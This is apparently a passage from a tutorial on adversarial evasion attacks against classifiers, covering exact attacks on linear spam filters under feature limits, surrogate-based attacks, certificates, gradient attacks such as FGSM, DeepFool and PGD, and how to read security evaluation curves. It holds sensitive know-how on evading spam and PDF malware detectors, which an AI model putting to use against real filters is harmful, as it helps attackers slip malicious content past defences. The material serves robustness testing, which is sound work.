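The ℓ1 solution in the table sets "prize" to −0.25, which is impossible if features must stay between 0 and 1. The obvious fix is to solve the problem without these limits and then clip the solution, moving each out-of-range feature to the nearest permitted value. According to Hein and Andriushchenko, the main attacks of the time handled the limits this way.

Clipping can fail badly. A budget of just over 1.5 is enough for an ℓ1 attack to evade the filter, but the unlimited ℓ1 attack uses its whole budget to lower "prize", which clipping then returns to 0. The result scores 1 however large the budget is, so a tester would wrongly conclude that no ℓ1 attack can evade the filter.

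The exact solution also uses the room rᵢ, which is how far feature i can move in the direction that lowers the score. This is the distance down to the feature's lower limit if its weight is positive, or up to its upper limit if its weight is negative. In the toy message, rᵢ = 1 for all four features.

**ℓ1.** The attacker moves the feature with the largest absolute weight to its limit, then the next largest, and so on until the budget runs out, which may leave the last feature partway. This greedy strategy is optimal because shifting any of the budget to a feature with a smaller absolute weight would lower the score less. In the toy filter, moving "prize" to its limit uses 1 unit and lowers the score from 5 to 1. Moving "click" or "meeting" by half a unit, at a rate of 2 per unit, then lowers it to 0. The crossing distance is therefore 1.5, compared with 1.25 if "prize" had no limit.

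The unlimited ℓ1 attack changes one feature, while this one moves features to their limits until the budget runs out. *Mind the box* (2021), a paper on attacking image classifiers, shows that the number of features changed depends on both the weights and the image. If pixel values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a pixel can move by a half on average before reaching its limit, so an ℓ1 budget of 20 changes about 40 pixels. According to the paper, this partly justifies some earlier attacks that spread each ℓ1 step over several pixels for efficiency.

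**ℓ∞.** Each feature moves by the budget or by its room, whichever is smaller, so the lowest score is

g(x0) − Σ |wᵢ| · min(d, rᵢ)

Clipping is exact here because one feature's unused budget can't be transferred to the others. To find the crossing distance, the tester has to raise d until this expression reaches 0. Clipping the solution to the unlimited problem can give the wrong distance, since the remaining features may have to move farther to make up the difference. The toy filter's ℓ∞ crossing distance stays at 5/9 because no feature reaches its limit before d reaches that value.

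**ℓ2.** Suppose a feature has moved by |δᵢ| and hasn't reached its limit. Moving it slightly farther lowers the score at a rate of |wᵢ| and raises the squared length of the change at a rate of 2|δᵢ|. At the best solution, the ratio of these rates must be the same for every feature still free to move, or the attacker could gain by shifting effort from one to another. So the free features move in proportion to their weights, and the rest sit at their limits:

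size of the change to feature i = min(t·|wᵢ|, rᵢ)

Only the number t is unknown. As t grows, feature i stops changing when t reaches rᵢ/|wᵢ|. In the toy filter, "prize" stops at t = 0.25, "click" and "meeting" at 0.5, and "regards" at 1. The total change has length 1.25 at t = 0.25 and about 1.80 at t = 0.5, so with a budget of 1.5 only "prize" has stopped. Setting the squared length equal to the squared budget gives 1 + (4 + 4 + 1)t² = 2.25, so t is about 0.37.

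| Method, ℓ2 budget of 1.5 | Change to the four features | Length | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ignore the limits (not a valid input) | (−1.2, −0.6, 0.6, 0.3) | 1.5 | −2.5 |
| clip afterwards | (−1, −0.6, 0.6, 0.3) | 1.35 | −1.7 |
| exact | (−1, −0.75, 0.75, 0.37) | 1.5 | −2.35 |

The exact method gives the other words the part of the budget that "prize" can't use, which clipping wastes. To find the crossing distance, the tester picks the t that brings the score to 0 instead of the one that uses up the budget. The score reaches 0 at t = 0.2, before any word reaches its limit, so the ℓ2 crossing distance is still 1.

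Hein and Andriushchenko prove that computing the crossing distance under any of the three norms takes at most on the order of n·log n steps for n features, about as many as sorting n numbers. This is very little computation even for the 290,000 features of the Hotmail filters.

Sometimes the limits rule out evasion. In *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, Croce and Hein (2019) handle this case by moving every feature to whichever of its limits lowers the score. This gives the lowest score that the limits allow, so if that one score isn't below 0, no attack works under any norm or budget.

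Limits can only increase the crossing distance, so the simple formula always gives a lower bound on it. A tester who uses the formula instead of the exact answer will understate the filter's robustness, though perhaps not by much. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) studies neural networks whose scores are linear within regions, and reports that including the limits raised its proven lower bounds by 20% on average.

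The same paper describes a shortcut for classifiers with many boundaries, such as those with many classes. The tester computes all the simple distances, sorts them from smallest to largest, and then computes the exact distances in that order. She can stop once the smallest exact distance so far is below the next simple distance, because no later boundary can be nearer.

### Words that are present or absent

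A real message contains each word a whole number of times, so it can't match the ℓ2 solution (0.2, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2). Rounding that solution to whole numbers gives (0, 1, 0, 0), the message "click", which scores 1 and doesn't get through.

If every change uses the same amount of the distance budget, the attacker can again find the exact solution by sorting. She ranks the changes by how much each lowers the score, then makes them in that order until the budget runs out or no remaining change would lower the score.

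For "prize, click", this gives scores of 5, 1, −1, −3 and −4 after zero to four changes. If some changes use more of the budget than others, she has to solve the knapsack problem instead.

The ℓ1 problem with values between 0 and 1 gives the same five scores at budgets of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Each word has a room of exactly 1, so with a whole-number budget the greedy filling changes each word fully or not at all. The results differ only at fractional budgets. The ℓ1 crossing distance of 1.5 corresponds to a message that no one can write, but it correctly implies that changing one word is not enough.

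### Working from estimated weights

An attacker who has only a surrogate solves the problem for its weights ŵ and applies the result to the target. Under an ℓ2 budget she makes the change −d·ŵ/‖ŵ‖, and the target's score falls by

d · (w·ŵ)/‖ŵ‖ = d · ‖w‖ · cos θ

where θ is the angle between w and ŵ. With the true weights it would have fallen by d·‖w‖, so the cosine is the share of the attack that survives the transfer. The crossing distance becomes g(x0)/(‖w‖·cos θ). At an angle of 60 degrees it doubles. At 90 degrees the attack has no effect, and beyond that it raises the score.

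Suppose the attacker knows the sign of each weight in the toy filter but not its size, and uses weights of (1, 1, −1, −1). Then w·ŵ = 4 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 9, the two vectors have lengths 5 and 2, and the cosine of the angle between them is 9/10. The ℓ2 crossing distance grows from 1 to 1.11, an increase of only about 11%, although some of her weights are far from the true ones.

How much a wrong surrogate matters depends on the norm:

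| Distance | What the attacker needs to know | Crossing distance, true weights | Crossing distance, surrogate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ℓ∞ | the sign of each weight | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| ℓ2 | the direction of w | 1 | 1.11 |
| ℓ1 | the heaviest feature and its sign | 1.25 | 1.25 to 5 |

The ℓ∞ attack is still optimal, because it uses only the signs of the weights. For the ℓ1 attack, the surrogate treats all four words as equally good, so the result depends on which one the attacker picks. "Prize" gives the optimal 1.25, and "regards" gives 5. The choice also matters when words can only be present or absent. An attacker who starts with "regards", "click" and "meeting" lowers the score only to 0 with those three changes and needs all four to evade the classifier, when two would have been enough.

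*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) compared surrogates and targets trained to tell handwritten eights from nines. It measured the cosine between each pair's gradients, which is cos θ for linear classifiers. The higher the cosine, the more closely the changes computed on the surrogate resembled those computed on the target. A tester can calculate the cosine quickly, without running any attacks. According to the paper, however, it is only a relative measure, because the damage also depends on the size of the target's gradient, which is the factor ‖w‖ in the linear formula.

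Rescaling a filter changes ‖w‖ but not its decisions, so a tester comparing two linear targets should look at g(x0)/‖w‖ for the messages she cares about, as well as the cosine.

### Why a failed attack is a proof

Zhao contrasts the evidence from failed attacks with a certificate, a proof that no change within a given distance alters the classifier's decision. A defence that has survived known attacks may still fail against a stronger one. Certificates don't have this weakness, but they are often conservative, so a classifier may be more robust than anyone can prove.

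For a linear score, the two kinds of evidence coincide. The attack reaches a score of g(x0) − d_max·‖w‖\*, and Hölder's inequality proves that no input within the budget scores lower. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.9, the best attack on the toy filter scores 0.5. If the filter still blocks that input, it blocks every input within 0.9 of the original. Hein and Andriushchenko prove a lower bound on the crossing distance for any classifier with a smooth score and show that linear classifiers attain it. For other scores, the bound requires a limit on how steep the score can become anywhere nearby, and this usually leaves a gap between the distance the tester can prove safe and the distance at which she can find an attack.

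Limits on features don't spoil the proof. Take the ℓ1 attack with a budget of 1.5, which brings the toy message to a score of 0. To check that nothing scores lower, add a price of 2 per unit of distance to the score and minimise the total, g(x) + 2·d(x, x0). Each feature now contributes separately. Deleting "prize" lowers the score by 4 and costs 2, a net reduction of 2. Changes to "click" and "meeting" break even, and changing "regards" isn't worth the price. The lowest total is therefore 5 − 2 = 3, and every permitted input satisfies

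g(x) ≥ 3 − 2·d(x, x0)

At a distance of 1.5 the right-hand side is 0, the same as the attack's score, so the attack is optimal. A reader needs only the penalty of 2 to verify this, without repeating the search. A fixed penalty is therefore useful for proving that an attack is optimal, even though it was a poor way to select an attack with a particular budget.

The inequality also covers messages with whole words, since these are a subset of the inputs with values between 0 and 1. It gives lower bounds on the score of 1 for one change, −1 for two and −3 for three, which are exactly the scores that sorting found. With the unequal costs from the knapsack example, the corresponding argument is still valid, but its bound is no longer tight. It proves that evasion costs at least 2.75, while the true minimum is 4.

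Guarantees for a linear score also combine across norms. Suppose a published test gives the toy filter's score of 5 and its unlimited crossing distances under ℓ1 (1.25) and ℓ∞ (5/9), but not its weights. *Provable robustness against all adversarial ℓp-perturbations for p ≥ 1* (2019) observes that if a linear classifier's decision is the same throughout an ℓ1 ball and an ℓ∞ ball, it is also the same on every line segment joining a point in one ball to a point in the other, because all inputs with the same decision lie on one side of a flat boundary.

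The two published distances give a lower bound on the ℓ2 crossing distance, which was not measured in the test. They imply that the largest absolute weight is 4 and that the absolute weights sum to 9. Of all sets of four weights that meet both conditions, (4, 4, 1, 0) has the greatest ℓ2 length, √33 ≈ 5.74. The ℓ2 crossing distance must therefore be at least 5/5.74 ≈ 0.87, and the true value is 1.

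A certificate applies only to the problem the tester wrote down. If her feasible set includes inputs that no spammer could produce, the proof still holds for the messages a spammer can produce, but the best attack she found may not be one of them. If the set leaves out something a spammer can do, such as deleting words, the attack is still real, but the proof doesn't rule out evasion by a spammer who deletes words.

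## When the score is not linear: gradients and adversarial examples

The exact solution for a linear score relies on a given change having the same effect wherever it starts. Most modern classifiers lack this property. Suppose the designer of the toy filter decides that "prize" and "click" are more suspicious together than apart, and adds 2 points when both occur:

g(x) = 4x₁ + 2x₂ − 2x₃ − x₄ + 2x₁x₂ − 1

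The message "prize, click" now scores 7. "Prize" no longer has a fixed weight, because the score rises with x₁ at a rate of 4 + 2x₂, which depends on "click". The gradient ∇g(x) lists these rates for all the features. At x0 = (1, 1, 0, 0), it is (6, 4, −2, −1).

Close to any point where the score is smooth,

g(x + δ) ≈ g(x) + ∇g(x)·δ

The right-hand side is a linear score with the gradient as its weights, so the attacker can use the linear solution as long as δ is small. If the toy features can take any real value, this approximation gives an ℓ2 crossing distance of 7/√57 ≈ 0.93. But an attacker who moves that far against the gradient reaches a score of 0.72, not 0, because the weights on "prize" and "click" both fall as those features shrink. The true crossing distance is 1.03.

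After taking a step, the attacker can compute the gradient at the new point and take another. Most attacks on non-linear classifiers work like this, repeatedly solving a linear problem with a small budget. The norm determines the shape of each step, as it did for a linear score.

### The 2013 algorithm

In the early 2010s, some researchers hoped that non-linear classifiers would resist evasion. Biggio and Roli recount that Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov tested a PDF malware detector against the most aggressive strategy they could think of, which worked on only 0.025% of malicious files. The detector was an SVM with an RBF kernel, which scores a file by its similarity to training examples and so has a curved boundary. Biggio and Roli explain that the attack suited linear classifiers but was too simple for this one. Šrndić and Laskov later used a gradient attack to show that such detectors were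 vulnerable.

That gradient attack came from the 2013 paper by Biggio and colleagues, whose algorithm has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient at the current point and rescale it to length 1.
2. Move a fixed distance t in the opposite direction.
3. If the new point is farther than d_max from x0, project it back onto the edge of the feasible set. With an ℓ2 budget and no other limits, this means shrinking the whole change to length d_max.
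4. Stop if the last step lowered the objective by less than a small number ε. Otherwise go back to step 1.

(The paper prints the subtraction in the stopping rule the wrong way round, so that an attack following it literally would stop after its first successful step.)

On the modified toy filter with an ℓ2 budget of 1.04, a single step of that length against the first gradient lowers the score to 0.06, so the filter still blocks the message. The lowest score within the budget is about −0.04, and the attacker can approach it by taking small steps and correcting her direction after each one.

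When features must be whole numbers, gradient steps pass through inputs that can't exist. Biggio and colleagues instead move to a permitted neighbour, choosing the one whose change best matches the direction of descent and checking that it lowers the objective. In the toy filter, the first such move deletes "prize" and lowers the score from 7 to 1. At the start, the rates were 4 for deleting "click" and 2 for adding "meeting". With "prize" gone, both rates are 2, so an attacker who ranked the words only once, at the start, would be using outdated weights.

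A linear classifier's gradient is the same everywhere. In the PDF experiment, the attack on a linear SVM therefore kept adding the same keyword, usually "/Linearized", until that keyword reached its maximum count, then moved on to the next. This is the greedy ℓ1 solution. With the threshold set to block 0.5% of legitimate files, adding 5 to 10 keywords was enough to evade the linear SVM almost every time.

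### Pulling the search towards legitimate examples

When the score is non-linear, the search can stop at a local minimum, where no small change lowers the score, even though a much lower score exists elsewhere within the budget.

Flat regions cause a similar problem. The neural networks in the PDF experiment computed a number h and converted it to a score between 0 and 1 with g = 1/(1 + e^(−h)). The gradient of g contains the factor g(1 − g), which is 0.25 at h = 0 but only about 0.00005 at h = 10. Rescaling the gradient keeps the steps from getting shorter, but each step hardly changes the score, so the stopping rule ends the search. For most malicious files, the attack on the networks stopped after a few steps without evading detection, so the networks looked much more robust than the SVMs.

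The other difficulty is that a classifier's score can take almost any value in a region with no training examples of either class. The score estimates how likely an input is to be malicious, not how common similar inputs are. An attacker working from a surrogate can't be confident that a low score in such a region will carry over to the target.

Biggio and colleagues deal with both problems by adding a term to the objective:

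minimise ĝ(x) − (λ/n)·Σ k((x − xᵢ)/h), over all x with d(x, x0) ≤ d_max

The sum runs over n examples that the classifier labels legitimate, and h is now a bandwidth, which sets how quickly an example's influence fades with distance. The function k is largest when x equals xᵢ. In the PDF experiment it was e^(−d/h), where d is the number of keywords by which two files differ and h is 10. A legitimate file 5 keywords away contributes about 0.61 to the sum, and one 50 keywords away contributes less than 0.01. The whole term, which Biggio and colleagues call the "mimicry" component, estimates how densely legitimate examples are packed around x. Subtracting it steers the attack towards dense areas, where the score is more reliable and usually negative.

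The extra term gives the search a direction even where the score is flat. With λ set to 500, the attack succeeded more often against the neural networks and the SVM with the curved boundary. It succeeded less often against the linear SVM, because the gradient of a linear score already points the right way everywhere and the extra term diverts the search. In the digit test, which used a linear SVM, the attack without this term produced a "3" that looked only slightly like a "7" but still fooled the classifier. With the term, the final image looked like a mixture of the two.

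A tester who has the network can avoid part of the problem by minimising h instead of g, since any change that lowers h also lowers g. This doesn't help with flat stretches inside the network.

### The smallest change to an image

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reached nearly the same problem from image recognition. For an image x and a wrong label l, they looked for the change r that solves

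minimise ‖r‖₂, subject to f(x + r) = l and every pixel staying between 0 and 1

where f(x + r) is the label that the network assigns. This is the minimum-distance attack with a chosen wrong class. They approximated it with the penalty form mentioned earlier, c·‖r‖ plus the loss on label l, which they minimised using L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method that estimates the curvature of a function from successive gradients. They then searched over c. The paper describes a search for the smallest c that produces the wrong label, which must be a slip. Since c multiplies the size of the change, the closest image should come from the largest c that still works. The same slip turns up in a later review, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), where the search raises c until the attack succeeds.

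For every network they studied and every image they tried, Szegedy and colleagues found a barely visible change that made the network misclassify the image. Their printed examples include varied photographs that the network AlexNet labelled "ostrich" after such changes.

Their results on handwritten digits matter more here, because they include linear classifiers. The table gives the average change per pixel (root mean square, on a scale from 0 to 1) that brought accuracy on the training images down to zero:

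| Classifier | Test error before the attack | Change per pixel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear, light penalty on weights | 7.4% | 0.062 |
| Linear, heavy penalty on weights | 20% | 0.14 |
| Network with two layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 |
| Network with two layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 |

The lightly penalised linear classifier was about as easy to fool as the networks. Random noise was far less effective than adversarial changes. When the noise was about sixteen times as strong as those changes, people could hardly read the digits, but the classifier still got half of them right.

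### Why many small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that linear behaviour is enough to make neural networks vulnerable to adversarial examples if the input has many features. Researchers had at first suspected that the networks were vulnerable because they were so non-linear.

Suppose an attacker can change each of n features by at most ε. As the ℓ∞ solution showed, she can shift a linear score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If the average absolute weight is m, the shift is ε·m·n. It therefore grows with n, even though no feature changes by more than ε.

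For comparison, suppose each feature moves up or down by ε at random. Most of the effects cancel, and if all the weights have size m, the typical shift is only ε·m·√n. With m = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the numbers are:

| Input | Features | Shift from the best attack | Typical shift from random noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| four-feature filter | 4 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 28 × 28 grey image | 784 | 3.9 | 0.14 |
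| 224 × 224 colour image | 150,528 | 753 | 1.9 |

This explains why an image classifier can label an image correctly under heavy noise but mislabel it when someone adds a faint pattern aligned with the classifier's weights.

Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that popular neural networks are close enough to linear for the same attack to work, because their designers favour nearly linear parts that are easy to train. They called the attack the fast gradient sign method. It takes one step:

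x = x0 + ε·sign(∇L(x0))

L is the loss on the correct label, and the sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with 1, 0 or −1. This is the ℓ∞ solution for a linear approximation of the loss.

For logistic regression, one step reaches exactly the worst input in the ℓ∞ ball, because the loss on a malicious input rises as the score falls, so the gradient of the loss points directly away from w. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell threes from sevens. The model misclassified 1.6% of the unaltered digits and 99% after one step with ε = 0.25.

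Under that budget, all 784 pixels can move by 0.25, giving an ℓ1 distance of 196, ten times what Biggio and colleagues allowed in their digit test. Goodfellow and colleagues defend the large budget by arguing that each pixel is essentially either ink or no ink and that people can still read the altered images.

With the same ε, a single step also caused an 89.4% error rate on all ten digits for a maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions. The network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. These figures are now dated and come from a small network that was not trained against attacks, but at the time they were good evidence that a linear attack could work on a non-linear classifier.

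### Is linearity really the cause?

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, reject the dimension argument. They point out that w·x, the weighted sum for the original image, also grows with the number of pixels, so the attack's shift needn't grow relative to the score it has to overcome.

To test this, they enlarged the images of threes and sevens from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear SVM at each size. Both had an error rate of 2.7%. To make the classifiers misclassify 99% of the images, they needed an ℓ2 change of 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large one. Spread over the pixels, that is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so the attack was no less visible with fifty times as many pixels.

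Under an ℓ∞ budget, the crossing distance of a linear score is g(x0)/‖w‖₁, so extra features help the attacker only if ‖w‖₁ grows faster than the scores of typical inputs. Enlarging a picture raises both together. Adding a word with a negative weight to a spam filter's vocabulary gives the attacker another way to lower the score without changing the score of any message that lacks the word. Lowd and Meek's attackers needed fewer changes when they had more words to choose from. The dimension argument therefore seems to describe correctly how small changes add up, but the number of features alone doesn't predict how vulnerable a classifier is.

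Tanay and Griffin also construct a linear problem with no adversarial examples. Each image has random noise on the left half, while the right half is all black in one class and all white in the other. A linear SVM trained on these images gives the left half no weight and every pixel in the right half equal weight. Moving an image to the boundary turns its right half grey, and moving it the same distance again produces an image that belongs to the other class. This matches the earlier case in which the filter's weights were proportional to the true ones, so no attack could change the decision without changing the true score.

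Their own explanation is that a boundary can tilt. If the training data hardly vary in some direction, a classifier can put a large weight on that direction and still classify most ordinary data the same way. In one of their calculations, the data's variance is a million times smaller in one direction than in another. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees towards the low-variance direction changes the classification of only 0.2% of the data.

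The original linear toy filter can show the same effect. If no training message contains the word "agenda", its weight doesn't affect accuracy on those messages, and a poorly designed learning algorithm could leave it at −10. The filter would probably still do well on ordinary tests, but adding "agenda" to "prize, click" would lower the score from 5 to −5. Tanay and Griffin found that penalising large weights during training prevents the most extreme tilting.

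*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) directly measures how linear real networks are. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that they are exactly linear within each of many small regions of the input space. The paper's method finds every point where a straight line between two inputs crosses from one region to another. If the linear explanation of adversarial examples were literally true, an image and its gradient-sign counterpart would lie in the same region.

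Sotoudeh and Thakur found many linear regions between the original image and the adversarial one. In one set of normally trained networks, the median line towards an adversarial image crossed 1.36 times as many regions per unit of length as a line in a random direction. On average, the gradients along the line differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250%. They conclude that the central assumption of the linear explanation is false.

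The gradient sign step is still a useful attack, because it only has to move the score far enough in the right direction, even if the linear approximation is a poor estimate of how far the score moves. But the result weakens the claim that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Networks trained to resist attacks crossed up to five times fewer regions than ordinary ones, so they were more linear. The linear formula suggests one possible explanation for their robustness, which is that a score can be linear around an input and still hard to move if its gradient is small compared with the score.

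### Later attacks as versions of one problem

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard's *DeepFool* (2015) applies the linear minimum-distance solution repeatedly. At each point it replaces the boundary with the flat boundary of the linearised score and moves to the nearest point on it:

δ = −g(x)·∇g(x)/‖∇g(x)‖²

It then computes a new gradient and repeats until the label changes. With several classes, it linearises the boundary with each rival class and moves to the nearest one. The paper notes that the two-class version is Newton's method for finding where a function of many variables equals zero.

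On the modified toy filter, the first step gives the score of 0.72 found above, and the second lowers it to 0.01. A slight further change gets the message through. The total change has length 1.05, compared with 1.03 for the shortest possible change. The attack ends slightly farther from x0 than necessary because each step is aimed at the boundary point nearest to the current position, not to x0. DeepFool's distances are therefore upper bounds on the crossing distance, though they are often tighter than those from a single gradient sign step. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes DeepFool's purpose as measuring robustness more accurately at a similar computational cost.

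Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner's attack, published in 2017, uses the penalty form. For two classes, its ℓ2 version is

minimise ‖x − x0‖² + c·max(g(x), −κ)

with the features kept within their limits. Here g is the gap between the two classes' scores before the network squashes them into probabilities, which avoids the flat output that stopped the 2013 attack. The number κ sets how far below 0 the attacker wants to go. With κ = 0 the attack looks for the smallest change that reaches the boundary, as in the clipped version described earlier. With κ = 1 it keeps going until the score is −1 and gains nothing by going lower.

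Projected gradient descent, which Aleksander Madry and colleagues made the usual test for neural networks in 2018, again uses a fixed budget. It starts at a random point within the budget and takes repeated gradient sign steps that raise the loss, clipping the result back into the ℓ∞ ball after each step. This is the 2013 algorithm without the mimicry term, except that it starts at a random point, uses a different norm and works on the loss instead of the score.

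The table puts all six attacks in the same notation, for a malicious input and two classes:

| Attack | Minimises | Constraint | Norm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient attack with mimicry, 2013 | score − λ × density of legitimate examples | distance ≤ d_max, plus limits on features | any; ℓ1 in the digit and PDF tests |
| L-BFGS attack, 2013 | c × distance + loss on the wrong label | pixels between 0 and 1 | ℓ2 |
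| Gradient sign step, 2014 | linearised score, in one step | distance ≤ ε | ℓ∞ |
| DeepFool, 2015 | distance | linearised score = 0, updated at each step | ℓ2, with versions for other norms |
| Carlini–Wagner, 2017 | squared distance + c × clipped score | pixels between 0 and 1 | ℓ2, with versions for ℓ0 and ℓ∞ |
| Projected gradient descent, 2018 | score, in many steps | distance ≤ ε | mostly ℓ∞ |

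If the score is linear and the features have no limits, all of these attacks move the input in the best direction for their norm, apart from the effects of mimicry and a random start. They differ in how far they move the input and how they handle a gradient that changes along the way.

Most of these attacks are now used mainly as baselines or as parts of newer ones. The best guide to current methods is probably the 2025 benchmark by Cinà and colleagues, which tested 102 attacks on nine image networks and found that APGD, DDN, PDPGD and σ-zero consistently did best. APGD is projected gradient descent with an automatic step size, and it needs more computation than PDPGD. The other three look for the smallest successful change, with σ-zero designed for ℓ0 and DDN for ℓ2. In 2026, someone testing an image classifier would normally start with one of these four that suits the norm of her budget.

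### Who discovered it?

Many accounts of adversarial examples begin with Szegedy and colleagues. The 2020 survey *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* credits them with first showing that small perturbations can mislead a classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues also start from that "intriguing discovery" and cite none of the earlier work on spam.

Biggio and Roli trace the field to the spam filter studies of 2004 and 2005, rather than to 2014, when the Szegedy paper appeared at a conference. They also point to a 2007 workshop on machine learning in adversarial environments. In their view, researchers working on deep networks later rediscovered several things security researchers already knew, including attacks through surrogates and projected gradients.

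Biggio and Roli have a stake in this because they helped develop the 2013 attack, and they overstate one detail. They say the 2013 paper contained the first adversarial digits against non-linear classifiers, but its digit test used a linear SVM. The non-linear classifiers in that paper were PDF malware detectors.

The publication history does support their main point, though. The spam studies had already posed evasion as an optimisation problem and solved it for linear filters, and the 2013 paper had extended the attack to non-linear scores before Szegedy and colleagues posted theirs that December. Biggio and Roli themselves describe the two 2013 papers as parallel discoveries with different aims. Szegedy and colleagues showed that barely visible changes are enough to fool a leading image classifier, which neither the spam studies nor the PDF experiment had shown. *Adversarial Attacks and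 Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) credits them with the first attack on deep neural networks that classify images, which is a narrower claim than the 2020 survey's and is compatible with the earlier history.

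## Running the test and reading the result

The tester first fixes the false positive rate, because a filter that blocks everything is impossible to evade. She scores the legitimate test emails and sets the threshold so that the filter blocks, say, 1% of them. The attacker doesn't control legitimate mail, so this rate stays the same throughout the test and the attack raises only the false negative rate.

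She then works through the malicious test inputs:

1. Score each input without changes. Any input that the classifier already accepts counts as a false negative at every budget.
2. For each detected input, find the lowest score within a budget of 1, then 2, and so on.
3. At each budget, work out what share of all the malicious inputs the classifier accepts.
4. Plot that share against the budget.

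The result is the security evaluation curve. For example, a test could run the original toy filter on four spam messages: "click, meeting", "prize", "click" and "prize, click". The filter misses the first without an attack. The next two need one change each to evade it and the last needs two, so the false negative rate is 25% at a budget of 0, 75% at 1 and 100% at 2.

The left end of the curve is the ordinary false negative rate, and the budget at which the curve reaches 50% is the median crossing distance. The area between the curve and the 100% line is the average crossing distance, which here is (0 + 1 + 1 + 2)/4 = 1. Papers on image classifiers usually plot robust accuracy instead, the share of inputs that the classifier still gets right, which falls as the budget grows.

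If the false negative rate drops when the budget increases, it's a sign that the search failed, because the larger budget still allows every change that the smaller one did.

### Why one budget is not enough

The earlier example of two filters, with crossing distances of 1, 1, 6 and 6 words for filter A and 3 words each for filter B, gives these false negative rates:

| Budget (words) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
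| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filter A | 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Filter B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The curves cross between budgets of 2 and 3 words.

Biggio and Roli's robot-vision experiment included a classifier that rejects images too far from its training examples. It made some extra mistakes when there was no attack. It did better than an ordinary SVM against small changes, but lost that advantage against larger changes.

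*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 image classifiers that other researchers had built to resist attacks. Two of the CIFAR-10 networks had robust accuracies of 70.3% and 58.9% at the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5, but the second was more robust at larger budgets. Across a range of ℓ2 budgets, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places in the ranking.

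A crossing between two curves matters only if it falls within the budgets that the attacker might have. It may also be due to sampling error. With 250 malicious test inputs, a measured rate of 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so two curves that stay a point or two apart may well be too close to rank reliably.

### The 2013 experiments

Biggio and colleagues first tried their attack on handwritten digits, mainly to show what it does to an image. They trained a linear SVM on 100 randomly chosen images of threes and sevens, then attacked a three that the SVM classified correctly. The attacker had complete knowledge of the classifier. Each step changed the image by 10 grey levels in total, so 500 steps used up the ℓ1 budget of 5,000.

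The score fell quickly without the mimicry term and more slowly with it. This illustration used a single image, so it has no error rate.

The PDF experiment used 500 malicious files from a public malware collection and 500 legitimate ones from the web. The researchers split them at random into 500 for training and 500 for testing, repeated this five times, and averaged the results. Each feature was the number of times a keyword occurred in the file's structure, capped at 100. A typical training set contained about 100 keywords.

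The attacker could only add keywords, with a budget of 0 to 50 additions. The group measured the false negative rate with the false positive rate fixed at 0.5%. If half of each test set was legitimate, that rate allows about one false positive among 250 legitimate files, so one or two unusual files could move the threshold noticeably. Averaging over five splits reduces this effect, but the height of the curves is probably less reliable than their shape.

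Five to ten additions were enough to evade the linear SVM almost every time, regardless of how heavily training penalised errors. The SVM with an RBF kernel was somewhat harder to evade, though its curve had a similar shape.

The linear curve rises steeply because the attack keeps adding the keyword with the most negative weight. Counts were capped at 100 and the budget at 50, so the attack would need a second keyword only in files that already contained more than 50 copies of the first. For nearly every other file, the crossing distance is its score divided by the size of that weight, rounded up to a whole number of additions. The curve therefore depends on how the scores of malicious files compare with that weight.

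This also helps explain why attackers with limited knowledge did nearly as well. They trained a surrogate on 100 files, a fifth as many as the target was trained on, and labelled them with the target's predictions. Using the true labels gave similar results, because the target classified almost every file correctly. To attack the linear SVM, they only had to use the surrogate to find a keyword with one of the most negative weights, which takes much less data than estimating all 100 weights accurately.

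However, the setting favoured these attackers. Their 100 files came from the test set, so they closely resembled the target's training data, and the attackers may have trained the surrogate on some of the files they later used it to disguise.

### Neural networks that only looked robust

The curve for the neural networks barely rose when the attack used only the score. A tester who ran only that attack would have chosen a neural network over either kind of SVM.

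The search had stalled in the flat regions described earlier. The group showed this with a second set of curves, which rose much higher because the attack included the mimicry term. A successful attack counts whichever method finds it, so the higher of two curves for the same classifier is always closer to the classifier's true vulnerability. A tester can get closer still by running several attacks and keeping the smallest successful change found for each input.

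A tester can also spot a stalled search from a single run, because the gradient is close to zero, the attack ends after a few steps, and most of the budget is unused. An attacker who can't evade a linear classifier still uses the budget as long as useful changes remain, so a tester should suspect a stalled search when the score is above the threshold and budget is left over.

### One file in 4,000

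*Detection of Malicious PDF Files Based on Hierarchical Document Structure* (Šrndić and Laskov, 2013) used a much larger collection of about 600,000 real PDF files. It is the source of the 0.025% evasion rate mentioned earlier, which is one malicious file in 4,000.

They admitted they had no rigorous explanation. Biggio and Roli quote their guess that the classifier hid the useful features behind a complicated transformation that an attacker would find hard to invert. But an attacker can follow the gradient without inverting the transformation.

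The 0.025% figure therefore measured one attack. A large collection of files makes such a measurement more precise, but gives no information about untried attacks. The gradient attack that later overturned the result appeared in *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, a study by Šrndić and Laskov (2014) of attackers with only partial knowledge of a deployed classifier.

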